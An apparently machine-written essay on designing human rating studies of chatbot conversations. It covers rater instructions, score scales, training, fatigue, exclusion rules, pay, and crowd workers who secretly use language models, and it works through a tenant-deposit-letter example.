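> The top of the page shows the user's goal and a fact sheet. Below are three conversations with AI assistants, in random order. Judge only the assistants' messages. A computer program wrote the user's messages. If the user is rude or vague, judge how well the assistant coped. If the user contradicts the fact sheet, tick "faulty user" and score the conversation anyway. "Helpful" means the assistant brought the user closer to the goal. Ignore friendliness unless the goal is comfort. Check important claims against the fact sheet, and don't look anything up elsewhere. Don't reward or punish length itself. Ask whether the user could use the extra text. If the fact sheet says the assistant should refuse a request, give a clear refusal a 4, or a 5 if it also offers a good alternative. Give a 1 for refusing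 any other request. Before scoring, tick any conversation that leaves out a fact the user needs or contains a false claim that matters. Score each conversation using the table. You can give equal scores. If you do, say which assistant's help you would rather have, and whether you are sure, leaning or guessing.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The user could use the result as it is |
| 4 | The user would have to make a small, obvious change |
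| 3 | The result is correct so far, but the user has a lot left to do |
| 2 | The result has an error or gap that would harm the user, or is too vague to act on |
| 1 | The user got nothing usable |

### The reasons for the changes

Raters need to know whose messages to judge, which ACUTE-Eval shows with colour. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, showed raters the full conversation and highlighted the one exchange to score. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) had people and language models judge customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. The instructions for the models said that a simulator had written the customer's messages and that these didn't count, but the instructions for people left this out. People probably need the rule at least as much, since an irritating customer can lower a reader's opinion of the whole conversation.

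The "faulty user" box is for mistakes made by the simulated user. If the simulated tenant gives the deposit as 1,150 euros and later as 1,500, B may write a letter with the wrong amount as a result. The team should decide before the study what to do with such transcripts. Dropping only the ticked ones could unfairly favor B, because a confusing question from B may have caused the contradiction. It is safer to rerun the scenario for all three models, or to report the results with and without it.

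Rater instructions have to define "helpful" in terms of the user's goal because the same reply can be right for one person and wrong for another. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) studies chatbots that offer sympathy in place of help. In one of its 230 scenarios, someone with newly diagnosed diabetes and no insurance asks how to afford insulin. The chatbot mostly reassures them and adds that "there are programs out there". In another, someone whose colleague stole credit for an idea wants to vent and says they don't want advice. A sympathetic reply gets the top score of 3 for serving the user's goal, and a reply that suggests talking to the manager gets a 1.

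Ariel and Laban use what they call a deletion test to separate warmth from help. The rater mentally crosses out every sentence that only offers support and asks whether the rest is still a complete answer. If it is, the sympathy did no harm. If almost nothing remains, as in one reply about insulin, the sympathy has replaced the answer. They also warn raters not to give full marks for telling the user to see a professional, except in an emergency. The same applies when a tenant asks for a letter and is told to "contact a tenants' association", which is little help.

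A definition should also specify what it excludes. Chang and colleagues at the software company Uniphore define friendliness as warmth and consideration and add, "Judge the manner, not whether the request was resolved." Their definition of clarity excludes warmth and outcome, and their definition of resolution excludes manner. Without such exclusions, a rater who is pleased that the customer got a refund may rate the agent highly on everything.

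Whether raters should check facts depends on what the study measures. When a model helps tenants write a letter, real tenants often won't notice a false deadline, so a study of user satisfaction might tell raters not to check for errors. Raters do need to check if the study measures whether the letter would work. But if three raters each search for themselves, one may find the error while the other two miss it, or someone may find rules for another country. A fact sheet gives them all the same information. Chang and colleagues gave raters the agent's tools and the company's policy, which they could open to check whether the agent was allowed to do something.

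The same instructions suggest spending about a minute on each pair and warn that "it might hurt to think too much". A minute may be enough to judge tone, but it is very little time to work out from a policy document whether an agent solved the right problem. The team comparing A, B and C should time a few careful raters before suggesting a pace.

Studies score refusals differently. Chang and colleagues count a correct refusal as resolving the request. Ariel and Laban give a bare refusal 0 for meeting the user's goal but also 0 for misplaced sympathy, and have raters record the refusal. Aledhari and colleagues measured how far answers departed from an expert's, and every refusal got the worst score.

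That rule barely distorted the study's results, because only 82 of 29,140 ratings were of refusals, though 55 of those were for the two best models, Claude and Gemini. Excluding refusals improved Claude's score for departing from the expert answers on safety questions from 46.1 to 43.8 percent and left the overall ranking unchanged. In a study with many requests that a model ought to refuse, the rule could easily change which model ranks first.

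Telling raters to ignore length may not work, since people can prefer a longer reply without knowing why. The instruction at least gives them a better question to ask themselves, but researchers still need to check whether a model gets the highest ratings when the three transcripts are similar in length.

Raters can give equal scores because the follow-up question records any small preference. Chang and colleagues did not allow ties but asked raters for a confidence rating, with 0 meaning a guess, which lets them count guesses separately from real preferences.

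### Describing the points on the scale

Many studies describe only the ends of a scale. *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) asked crowd workers to rate how interesting whole conversations were, from 1 ("generic and dull") to 5 ("full of content and very engaging"). Neither label fits a conversation that is full of content but dull, and workers had to guess what a 3 meant.

A top score that is too easy to reach also makes conversations hard to tell apart. For naturalness, a 5 meant "as natural as two native English speakers". The workers rated two collections of conversations between people and three written by language models from 2021 and 2022. All five collections averaged between 4.63 and 4.92 for naturalness, while their averages for interest ranged more widely, from 3.44 to 4.55.

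*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes every point on its scale. Raters scored hints that a system had whispered to someone during pauses in a conversation. A 3 means the hint was useful but the person didn't respond to it, and a 5 means they used it in the next turn. Raters can't distinguish these without reading on, so the instructions are to "Read PAST each whisper before rating it". The disadvantage is that a good hint gets a lower score if the person ignores it.

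The scale for the three-model study has a similar weakness, because it combines how finished the result is with how much harm it could do. A complete letter with a damaging error gets a 2, while an unfinished but correct draft gets a 3. Another team might prefer the complete letter. Defining each point on the scale makes this decision visible, whereas the vague instruction leaves it to each rater.

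Written rules still leave unclear cases. Finch and colleagues handled them in ABC-Eval by listing what didn't count as well as what did. In one example, a speaker says "You're crazy" to someone who thinks pizza is the best food. Raters shouldn't label this antisocial, because the speaker is expressing an opinion about pizza. Raters who were still unsure were to consider whether most people would find the reply "shockingly inappropriate". For the deposit scenario, the team could say that omitting the amount or moving-out date counts as leaving out a necessary fact, but omitting the postcode doesn't.

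### A friendly answer with an error

Suppose B apologises for the tenant's stress, praises them for keeping records, and writes a polished letter. The letter says the law gives the landlord 14 days to return the deposit, but the fact sheet says 30. C writes a curt letter with the right deadline and leaves a blank for the tenant's new address.

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean that the tenant would leave satisfied gives B a 5 and C a 3. A rater who takes it to mean that the tenant is more likely to get the money back gives B a 2, because the landlord can dismiss the letter by pointing out the mistake, and gives C a 4.

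If two of the three raters care about satisfaction, B wins 4.0 to 3.3. If two care about the money, C wins 3.7 to 3.0. The transcripts are the same, and all three raters read carefully and scored honestly, but the winner depends on which raters happened to get the page. More raters would make the result more stable, but it would then reflect how common each interpretation of the question is.

Under the revised instruction, B gets a 2 and C gets a 4. Raters using the deletion test would have missed the problem, because crossing out B's sympathy leaves a complete letter with the wrong deadline. This is one reason Ariel and Laban score several qualities separately. In one of their examples, a 52-year-old accountant asks how to become a neurosurgeon. The reply lists the steps and mentions the long training, but not how rarely anyone gets in at that age. It gets 2 out of 3 for serving the goal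 and 1 out of 3 for dealing with the obstacle.

### Testing the wording of a question

Before using ACUTE-Eval to compare chatbots in 2019, Li and colleagues tested 13 questions to find which wordings produced the most agreement among raters. Three asked which speaker was more engaging, four which was more interesting, three which was more human and three which was more knowledgeable. Raters compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot. Agreement was the share of raters who gave the more popular answer, so it couldn't fall below 50 percent.

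| Question about interest | Agreement |
|---|---|
| If one speaker is interesting and one is boring, who is more interesting? (shortened) | 86.7% |
| Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
| Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that poor phrasing can greatly reduce agreement, but their experiment is too small to show it. Each question got only about 20 answers, so a result of 87 percent is compatible with true agreement from about 66 to 96 percent, and a result of 70 percent with 50 to 85 percent. The conclusion is still plausible. The question about the more boring speaker may have produced lower agreement because some raters clicked the more interesting one out of habit.

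Comparing the best of four wordings with the worst also exaggerates the difference. If all four had a true agreement rate of 77 percent, the mean of their results, chance alone would produce a gap of about 19 points on average between the highest and lowest, which is more than the 17 points observed. To reliably detect a true difference between 70 and 87 percent, the researchers would have needed about 90 answers for each wording.

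There was no consistent pattern for the other qualities either. Asking raters to suppose that one speaker was knowledgeable and the other ignorant produced 100 percent agreement, compared with 85.0 and 88.9 percent for the two simpler questions about knowledge. But asking them to suppose that one speaker was human and the other a bot produced only 71.4 percent agreement, compared with 76.9 percent for each of the other two questions about sounding human.

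Li and colleagues used one handpicked pair of conversations for each task, which would be a problem even in a larger experiment of this kind. The weak chatbots repeated themselves a lot, which raters are known to dislike. Raters could have answered every question by picking the speaker who didn't repeat things, and they would have agreed well about "knowledge" without considering it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that raters understood a question as intended.

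A better test uses conversations with a known difference in the quality the question asks about. Chang and colleagues came close to this by telling an agent to perform well, adequately or badly on one criterion, such as friendliness. They then showed people 150 pairs of conversations, and in 73 percent of the pairs, the majority of three raters picked the conversation that was supposed to be better. The pairs where the majority didn't pick it are hard to interpret, because the agent may not have followed its instructions or the raters may have understood the criterion differently.

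Inserting faults into good transcripts avoids this uncertainty and would also make a fairer test of the rating formats. To test the question about helpfulness, the team could make one copy of a transcript with a wrong deadline, one with a friendlier tone and one with padding. If the question works, raters should mark down the copy with the wrong deadline and score the friendlier one about the same as the original. If the friendlier one gains half a point, the definition of helpfulness needs more work. The team could also ask a few people to explain the question in their own words, which takes little effort and can reveal a misreading that high agreement between raters would hide.

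### Training and calibration

Training shows raters how to apply the instructions, and calibration checks that they apply them in the same way. In ABC-Eval, each of the eight labelling tasks began with three practice conversations, which Finch and colleagues edited to include cases that had confused raters in earlier trials. After labelling each conversation, raters saw where their labels differed from the researchers' and why. The third conversation was also a test, which raters passed if they made mistakes on fewer than two replies for the labels "antisocial" and "uninterpretable", or fewer than three for the other tasks.

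It isn't clear how much the training helped. In a trial with four undergraduates, agreement was 0.43 among everyone and 0.45 among those who passed. Finch and colleagues say the trial was too small to show whether the difference was real. The students did improve from one practice conversation to the next and said the training had helped them understand the tasks.

Aledhari and colleagues gave raters five practice questions, with example answers that experts had already scored. The raters discussed their scores as a group and had to reach at least 80 percent agreement with the experts before starting. This kind of threshold is a weak filter when there are only a few practice items. If each of five questions gets one score, a rater who matches the experts only 70 percent of the time will pass more than half the time. A team using such a threshold should also decide whether giving a 3 when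 the expert gave a 4 counts as agreement.

Worked examples are probably the most useful part of training, but they have to match the rules. In one from Ariel and Laban, a 60-year-old has $40,000 in retirement savings. The reply opens with three sentences of gushing reassurance, then explains the shortfall and gives three specific steps. The text left after the deletion test looks like a complete answer, so the reply should score 0 or 1 for misplaced sympathy. The example gives it a 2 because the opening takes up about 40 percent of the reply. Ariel and Laban call the case borderline, but a rater who learned from it might start counting sentences instead of checking what was left.

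### Whether training imposes the researchers' taste

Training can teach raters to give the answers the researchers want, so high agreement afterwards may show only that the raters learned those answers. In Ariel and Laban's study, two people recruited online scored 191 replies. Their agreement on misplaced sympathy, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the authors. This is good evidence that strangers can apply the authors' rules, but not that users want less sympathy. Ariel and Laban say that some users may prefer a gentler, less practical reply.

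When a study measures a defined behaviour, such as whether a model invents a law, raters who use their own definition are making a mistake that training should correct. But when a study measures ordinary preference, training can remove the preferences the researchers want to learn about.

Smith and colleagues asked workers to explain each choice between two chatbots' replies. Workers who chose the chatbot trained on dialogue often used words like "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges". Those who chose the one without dialogue training more often mentioned topics, such as "robot" or "paris". Smith and colleagues suggest that training workers to judge general quality, rather than whether a topic appeals to them, might make small differences between chatbots easier to detect. It probably would, but real users also like chatbots that talk about things they enjoy, so the training could make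 a study of preference more sensitive but less valid.

The study by Aledhari and colleagues may show how much the rating criterion matters. Its raters had learned to score how closely an answer followed an expert's, and two of the ten models did far better than the rest. The researchers point out that visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena show no such gap, and attribute this to the difference between faithfulness and preference. This is reasonable, but visitors also ask different questions, and the study's raters could have marked down correct answers that were organised differently from the expert's.

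The three-model study asks raters to spot false claims and missing facts, and also to say whose help they would rather have. The team should train raters thoroughly for the first task and show them the correct answers. For the second, it should explain only how to use the page. Before a similar task, Smith and colleagues tested workers on four pairs of replies in which one was clearly better, and gave them two attempts. In one pair, the wrong reply changed the subject to dog-walking when the other speaker had been describing a bad day. Researchers can use questions this easy to check that raters are reading, without teaching them which replies to prefer.

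### When to ask for written reasons

Raters' written reasons are most useful in a pilot, when the team can still change the question. If raters explain their helpfulness scores with "very polite" or "nice tone", the question needs a clearer definition of helpfulness. Reasons can also help explain a result, as they did in the study by Smith and colleagues. But people don't always know why they prefer something, so a sensible reason may not be the real one.

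Raters may also make better judgments when they have to explain them. In *InterMT* (2025), raters judged conversations that mixed text and images and wrote feedback on them. The paper reports that its structured feedback protocol raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points. Writing feedback may have made raters think harder, or the structure may have led them to consider the same things.

Asking raters to explain their scores takes time and may distort the scores. Ariel and Laban required a reason only for extreme scores. This makes raters pause before giving a 0 or a 3, but it also gives a tired rater a motive to choose a 1 or a 2. Asking for one sentence on a random quarter of pages, after the rater has submitted the scores, would avoid this. In the three-model study, that would give the team 30 explanations. The team could also ask for a few words whenever a rater ticks the box for a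 false claim, to identify the claim.

### Asking several questions at once

Asking several questions together saves reading time, but it risks a halo effect and can overload raters. In the first trial of ABC-Eval, raters worked with four to nine labels at a time. They complained that they had too much to keep track of, and their agreement was only 0.18. Finch and colleagues then split the labels into related groups of one to four, and agreement rose to 0.49.

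Part of the improvement came from the higher proportion of graduate students in the second trial. Among graduate students alone, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The smaller groups may not explain all of this increase, because both trials were tiny and the researchers also revised the instructions between them.

Asking about several qualities together can also help raters tell them apart. If raters can record separately that B was friendly, they may be less inclined to count its friendliness as helpfulness. Smith and colleagues suggest that side-by-side questions had this effect, but their evidence is mainly about one quality, interestingness. Their workers marked 70 percent of BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 70 percent as human-like, but only 44 percent as interesting.

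For each of the four chatbots, the shares for "engaging" and "human-like" were within four points of each other, so asking the questions side by side did little to separate those two qualities. All four scored lower on "interesting", perhaps because being interesting is harder than sounding human.

Studies from 2026 mostly keep the questions separate. *Lost in Delusion* showed raters one question at a time. Chang and colleagues showed raters the definition of one criterion and had them judge a block of pairs on it before moving on to the next criterion. Ariel and Laban had raters score three qualities of each reply in a fixed order and didn't let them change earlier scores.

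With separate blocks, raters in the three-model study would have to reread three sixteen-turn transcripts for every question, which is too much work for a small gain. It makes more sense to keep the two tick boxes and the helpfulness score on one page, because all three concern whether the tenant got something usable. If the team also wants to measure friendliness, it could add that question for half the raters. If those raters give B lower helpfulness scores than the other half do, the other half were probably counting B's friendliness as help.

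## Choosing raters and limiting fatigue

Raters who follow the same instructions can still disagree, because they know and want different things. A housing lawyer may notice that a letter cites the wrong law, while a tenant may notice that it sounds too stiff to send. The team comparing A, B and C has to decide whose judgment it wants and how much it can ask each rater to read.

### Kinds of raters

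Crowd workers do short paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Trained annotators practise one task until they apply its rules consistently. Researchers also recruit subject experts, students, and people who use the product.

| Raters | What they can judge | Agreement | Whose preferences the result represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Whether a conversation is clear, pleasant and easy to follow | Often low | People who do paid online tasks |
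| Trained annotators | Faults that written rules define, such as a missing amount | High if the rules are clear | Largely those of whoever wrote the rules |
| Subject experts | Whether advice is correct and would work | Better on facts than on taste | Members of their profession |
| Students | Long or demanding texts in subjects they have studied | Varies widely with the task | Young, educated people, often from one university |
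| Actual users | Whether they got what they wanted | Hard to measure, since each user has a different conversation | Users who bother to answer |

Smith and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that crowd workers and trained raters, such as researchers from one institution, can rank models in the same order. The trained raters agree with one another more and detect differences more readily. But some of their agreement may arise because people who work together probably share a view of what a good chatbot does.

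On matters of taste, experienced raters can disagree about which individual items are bad and still agree on which group is worse. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. Two members of the team, both experienced reviewers, labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. They agreed little on which uses were annoying (kappa 0.18), but both found a much larger share annoying in papers from 2026 (11.5 and 8.3 percent) than in papers from 2019 (1.6 and 0 percent).

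Low agreement doesn't prove that a group of raters is unsuitable. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology, picked from 70 applicants, compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models. On average, two students gave the same answer 53.9 percent of the time, while guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. Readers in an earlier study agreed more when judging stories on the same five qualities, but some of the stories they read came from much weaker models. A team therefore can't compare the reliability of students and crowd workers using agreement figures from different studies.

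A sample can also overrepresent some kinds of people. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which compared laypeople, law students, lawyers and language models, reports that its Prolific respondents were more educated and more liberal than the general population. Smith and colleagues collected ratings from US residents on weekdays between about 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time, which favours people who are free during office hours. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, 36 of the 47 raters used language models at least 40 times a week. Such frequent users may be less impressed by a chatbot's compliments than first-time users.

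A study doesn't always need an expert rater for every question. Only five of those 47 raters worked in law and six in healthcare, but everyone could rate all 62 questions because they had the experts' answers beside them. The fact sheet serves the same purpose for the tenants' letters, as long as it covers the errors that the models make.

Actual users need no persona, and companies can observe them without asking them any questions. Smith and colleagues mention conversation length and the share of users who return as possible measures of how engaging a chatbot is. These measures are hard to interpret for a practical assistant, because a tenant who talks to C for 20 minutes may be enjoying the help or still waiting for the letter.

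People who have rented a home in the last few years would be sensible raters for the three-model study, because they are similar to the intended users and a crowd platform can find them with a screening question. If the team doubts that its fact sheet is complete, it can also pay a housing adviser to check every transcript for legal errors, though the adviser's opinion of the tone matters much less.

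### The reading load

An exchange in the three-model study has about 130 words, counting the tenant's message and the reply. Each page has three transcripts of eight exchanges:

3 × 8 × 130 = 3,120 words

At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, one page takes 13 minutes to read, not counting time to score it or go back to check a deadline. Ten pages would take two hours and ten minutes. Four pages would take 52 minutes, or about an hour with scoring, and at four pages each the team would need 30 raters to complete all 120 pages.

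The reading takes 26 hours in total whether 12 people read ten pages each or 30 people read four. The larger group takes more time only because each extra rater has to learn the instructions, which adds three hours if the 18 extra raters need ten minutes each. But each person in the larger group supplies about 3 percent of the scores instead of 8 percent, so one eccentric rater affects the results less.

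The estimate of 130 words is low for current models. If replies averaged 300 words and the tenant's messages 20, a page would have 7,680 words and take 32 minutes. Two pages would then fill an hour, so the team would need 60 raters. The team should count the words in its pilot transcripts before deciding how many pages to assign.

Showing only two models at a time would cut the time per page to under nine minutes, but it would double the total reading, because comparing A with B, B with C, and A with C takes three pages for each scenario. Cutting the conversations from eight exchanges to six reduces the reading by a quarter, but risks missing faults that appear after the sixth exchange.

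### Fatigue and what resembles it

Fatigue is a decline in the care or accuracy of someone's judgments that results from earlier work and goes away with rest. A tired rater may skim the third transcript, forget the first one, or give them all the same score.

Learning, boredom and a shifting standard can all look like fatigue. Raters who are learning speed up, as tired raters do, but their judgments become more consistent. A well-rested rater can be bored by the second page, and a change of scenario may help more than a break. A rater whose standard shifts is as careful as before but no longer means the same thing by a 3. For example, someone who has read nine letters that end with "I look forward to your prompt response" may start to mark that sentence down.

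Raters may work faster for any of these reasons, so speed can't show which one is responsible. The scores are more informative. If they fall steadily while raters still put the three models in the same order, the raters' standard has probably shifted. If raters also begin to contradict one another and themselves, fatigue or boredom is more likely.

### Detecting fatigue and drift

Three studies from 2026 used different methods to look for such changes. Their raters judged tweets, sentences and short stories, not chatbot conversations.

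In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

The researchers also measured runs of identical labels, because a person who has stopped thinking tends to press the same button repeatedly. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the students. Some runs occur by chance, however. If a rater uses each label i for a share pᵢ of the items, and the items are in random order, then

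average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

About 15 percent of the final labels were positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 if the labels came in random order. The late runs were only slightly longer than that, so they would be weak evidence of fatigue without the fall in agreement.

Rating speed would have been a poor warning that agreement was about to fall. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

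The decline may have causes other than fatigue. The later batches coincided with deadlines and tests, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. A simpler possibility is that the students sat together and talked. They labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another, which would be very unlikely if they were working separately. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could still have discussed them. If they did, the early agreement was inflated, and part of the later fall came from working alone.

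To test whether each person stayed consistent, Zamaraeva and colleagues repeated 40 sentences from early in that person's order, in each of two batches, without saying so. One person gave the same label 76 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. Both drift and ordinary inconsistency lower these figures, so the direction of the changes matters. The first person reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and all four of that person's "annoying" labels for 2019 papers came in the second batch. The gap between 2019 and 2026 is more trustworthy than the percentage for either year, because the sentences were in random order and a growing dislike of the phrase would affect old and new papers alike.

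They also kept some 2019 sentences in the second batch because the frequency of a category can change how readily people apply it. Similarly, a rater who has seen no invented laws for several pages may start ticking the box for them when a claim is only vague.

The seven students in the study of short stories answered a question about fatigue afterwards. Four reported none. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe". Asking takes little time, but tired people may not notice that their judgment has worsened, and paid raters have a reason not to admit it. Asking only at the end also doesn't show which pages were affected.

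In the three-model study, repeating a whole page would take 13 minutes, and raters would probably recognise the landlord and the oven. The team can instead compare scores from first pages with scores from fourth pages. Since each rater gets the scenarios in random order, the average scores should be similar unless the raters have changed how they score. With 90 scores in each set, the team could detect a change of roughly half a point. The team would learn little from run lengths, because each person gives only 12 scores.

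### What balanced order can't remove

The raters in the study by Aledhari and colleagues each gave 620 ratings and reported spending about 60 hours on them, an average of nearly six minutes per rating. They were instructed to take breaks and to give no more than 60 ratings per session. This limit probably made little difference, because 60 ratings would take almost six hours at that pace and raters reported working one to four hours a day.

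The researchers used a balanced order to spread any remaining fatigue evenly across the ten models, but the tired raters' judgments are still in the data. If model A's true lead over model B is 0.4 points, and tired raters give all three transcripts the same score on a quarter of pages, the measured lead falls to 0.3 points. The team then needs about 1.8 times as many pages to detect it.

Fatigue can also favour one model even when the order is perfectly balanced. If B divides its replies with headings, a tired rater can skim them more easily than C's long paragraphs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a formula for this kind of change, which in slightly simplified notation is

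p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share of choices B would win if all raters were in their normal state, f is the share of judgments that raters make in a changed state, and δ is the effect of that state on B's chance of winning. If a third of the judgments come from tired raters, and fatigue raises B's chance of beating C by 12 percentage points, B gains four points overall. Adding more raters who get equally tired does not reduce this gain. The paper has no data from raters and mainly concerns people distressed by disturbing material, but the arithmetic applies to any state that many raters share. The only real remedy is to reduce f by shortening sessions.

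### Changes in the rater pool

The group of available raters can change even if no individual rater does. This is probably why Smith and colleagues saw scores vary from day to day and collected ratings of all four chatbots at the same time. For side-by-side choices, they spread the comparisons of each pair over several days across multiple weeks to even out the differences.

Differences between workers recruited on different days are most likely to distort the results when a team tests models one after another. If Monday's workers are 0.3 points more generous than Thursday's, and the team tests A on Monday and B on Thursday, A gains a 0.3-point lead that has nothing to do with the models. The three-model study avoids this because every page shows all three models. The team should still open places at different times, including weekday mornings, evenings and weekends, because otherwise all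 30 tenants may be people who were free on the same Tuesday.

### Checks, exclusions and pay

A known-answer item is a question that anyone who has read the page can answer, such as what the landlord said the tenant had broken. It should test whether raters read the page, not their taste. If the team rejected everyone who gave B's friendly letter a high score, the remaining raters would be those who already shared the team's view.

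Limiting how much each person can rate prevents a few fast or enthusiastic people from dominating the results. Smith and colleagues allowed each worker one conversation per chatbot when workers rated chatbots separately, and one for each combination of chatbot pair and question when they compared chatbots. In the three-model study, the four-page limit guards against fatigue and also caps each person's influence on the results.

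Timing checks work best for catching raters who submit too quickly to have read the text. Someone who submits a 3,120-word page after three minutes would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute. Less extreme speeds are harder to judge. In the study of short stories, one student took a median of 108 seconds to read two stories of roughly 530 words each and answer six questions. Even if the answers took no time, that is about 600 words a minute. The slowest student's median was 418 seconds.

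The researchers kept the fast student's answers because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the answers changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The small change shows that one person didn't decide the result, but it doesn't show that the student read the stories. The seven students together preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2 percent of the time. A student who answered at random would prefer them about half the time, and removing that student's answers would typically move the overall figure by only about one point.

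Internal consistency has a similar weakness. For six of the seven students, overall preference matched the answer on at least one specific quality fairly well, and the researchers take this as evidence against random answering. But a student who picked a side at random and clicked it for all six questions would have matched perfectly.

The team should write down its exclusion rules before it sees any scores, because otherwise it may notice problems mainly in raters who dislike its favourite model. Smith and colleagues used the same rules for all five of their methods. If a worker failed a check in one of the turn-by-turn tasks, they removed that worker's ratings from every method, so that no method benefited from a more reliable group of workers. The team can keep borderline raters in the data and run a second analysis without them. Aledhari and colleagues did this for a rater who agreed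 least with the expert answers in 68.4 percent of cases, and their main findings didn't change.

Excluding raters can bias a sample even when the rule sounds reasonable. Suppose that 20 of the 30 tenants prefer A's bluntness and ten prefer B's tact, and that the team removes the six who agree least with everyone else. All six will be tenants who prefer B. A's support rises from 67 to 83 percent, and the chance that two raters agree rises from 54 to 71 percent. The higher agreement makes the data look more reliable, but it comes from removing most of the raters who prefer B.

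A minimum reading time or a difficult comprehension question can also exclude more people from one group than from another. If people who struggle with formal English fail more often, the final sample will underrepresent the tenants who most need help with a letter. The team should report how many raters it excluded, why, and what scores those raters gave.

Pay affects how carefully raters can afford to read. The students who rated short stories each received $100 for all 60 pairs. At their median speeds, the fastest earned about $55 an hour and the slowest about $14, so reading carefully meant earning much less per hour. A fixed fee is easier to administer, but it should cover the time of a slow, conscientious rater. At $15 an hour, paying all 30 raters to read and score four pages would cost about $450, and cutting their pay to save $100 would not be worthwhile.

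### Raters who use language models

A rater who doesn't want to read 3,120 words can paste them into a chatbot and copy its scores. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched people's ChatGPT histories with their work on Prolific. The study covered 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model classified the chats that overlapped with each task, and by its classifications ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions. The rate did not clearly increase over that period.

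Five percent of the workers, or 21 people, accounted for 64 percent of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT for only about one submission in 20.

The 1 percent estimate could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers couldn't see those chats. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT. Workers may use AI more often to rate conversations than for the average task, since longer tasks were more likely to involve AI assistance. Better-paid tasks were also more likely to involve it, perhaps because they were harder, so fair pay alone won't prevent AI use.

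Other studies have found much higher rates. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using AI, but more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They counted people suspected of using AI for at least one written answer, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions of every kind. Xu and Malkin based their suspicions on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm them. These uncertainties are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the platforms, so the choice of platform probably matters a great deal.

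A high past approval rate does not protect against raters who use AI, because it hardly distinguishes between workers if nearly everything gets approved. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with approval rates above 98 percent on both platforms. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. In studies known to have banned AI, they approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision.

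It is hard to detect when raters use AI to choose their ratings. Language models can answer ordinary attention checks and comprehension questions, and Xu and Malkin cite studies in which people did barely better than chance at recognising text written by AI. Prolific's own detector covers only written answers, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, detection software classified all 456 comments from participants as human-written, which suggests that participants wrote their own comments but can't show whether they chose their own answers.

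*Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. Such a check can screen out most AI agents, but a person who watches the video and then pastes the transcripts into a chatbot would still pass.

Researchers may also wrongly accuse workers of using a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The most common sign was an "AI-like writing style", which 64 percent of the 44 mentioned. Only five people had used detection software. Of the 44, 39 percent had rejected submissions and 39 percent had blocked workers. A fluent writer could lose pay over a suspicion that nobody can check. Paying everyone, as Xu and Malkin did, lets researchers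 leave out doubtful data without punishing anyone.

In a rating study, the most useful sign that a rater is using a chatbot is probably copying text from the page, because the rater has to give the chatbot the transcripts. The page can record copying, though a rater could avoid this by taking a screenshot. Switching to another browser tab is weaker evidence, since people often visit other sites during online tasks. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but the quality of the data got worse.

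Chatbot-assisted ratings distort a study's result more when the chatbot's preferences differ more from the raters' own. In the study of short stories, a group of language-model judges favoured the reasoning models in 98.3 percent of pairs, while the students chose them 55.2 percent of the time. Under the formula from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the students' result would have risen by 0.4 points if 1 percent of choices had come from those judges, by 4.3 points at 10 percent, and by more than 34 points at 80 percent. Most chatbots and tasks will produce a smaller gap, but a study with the rate of chatbot use suspected on Mechanical Turk would mainly measure the chatbot's preferences.

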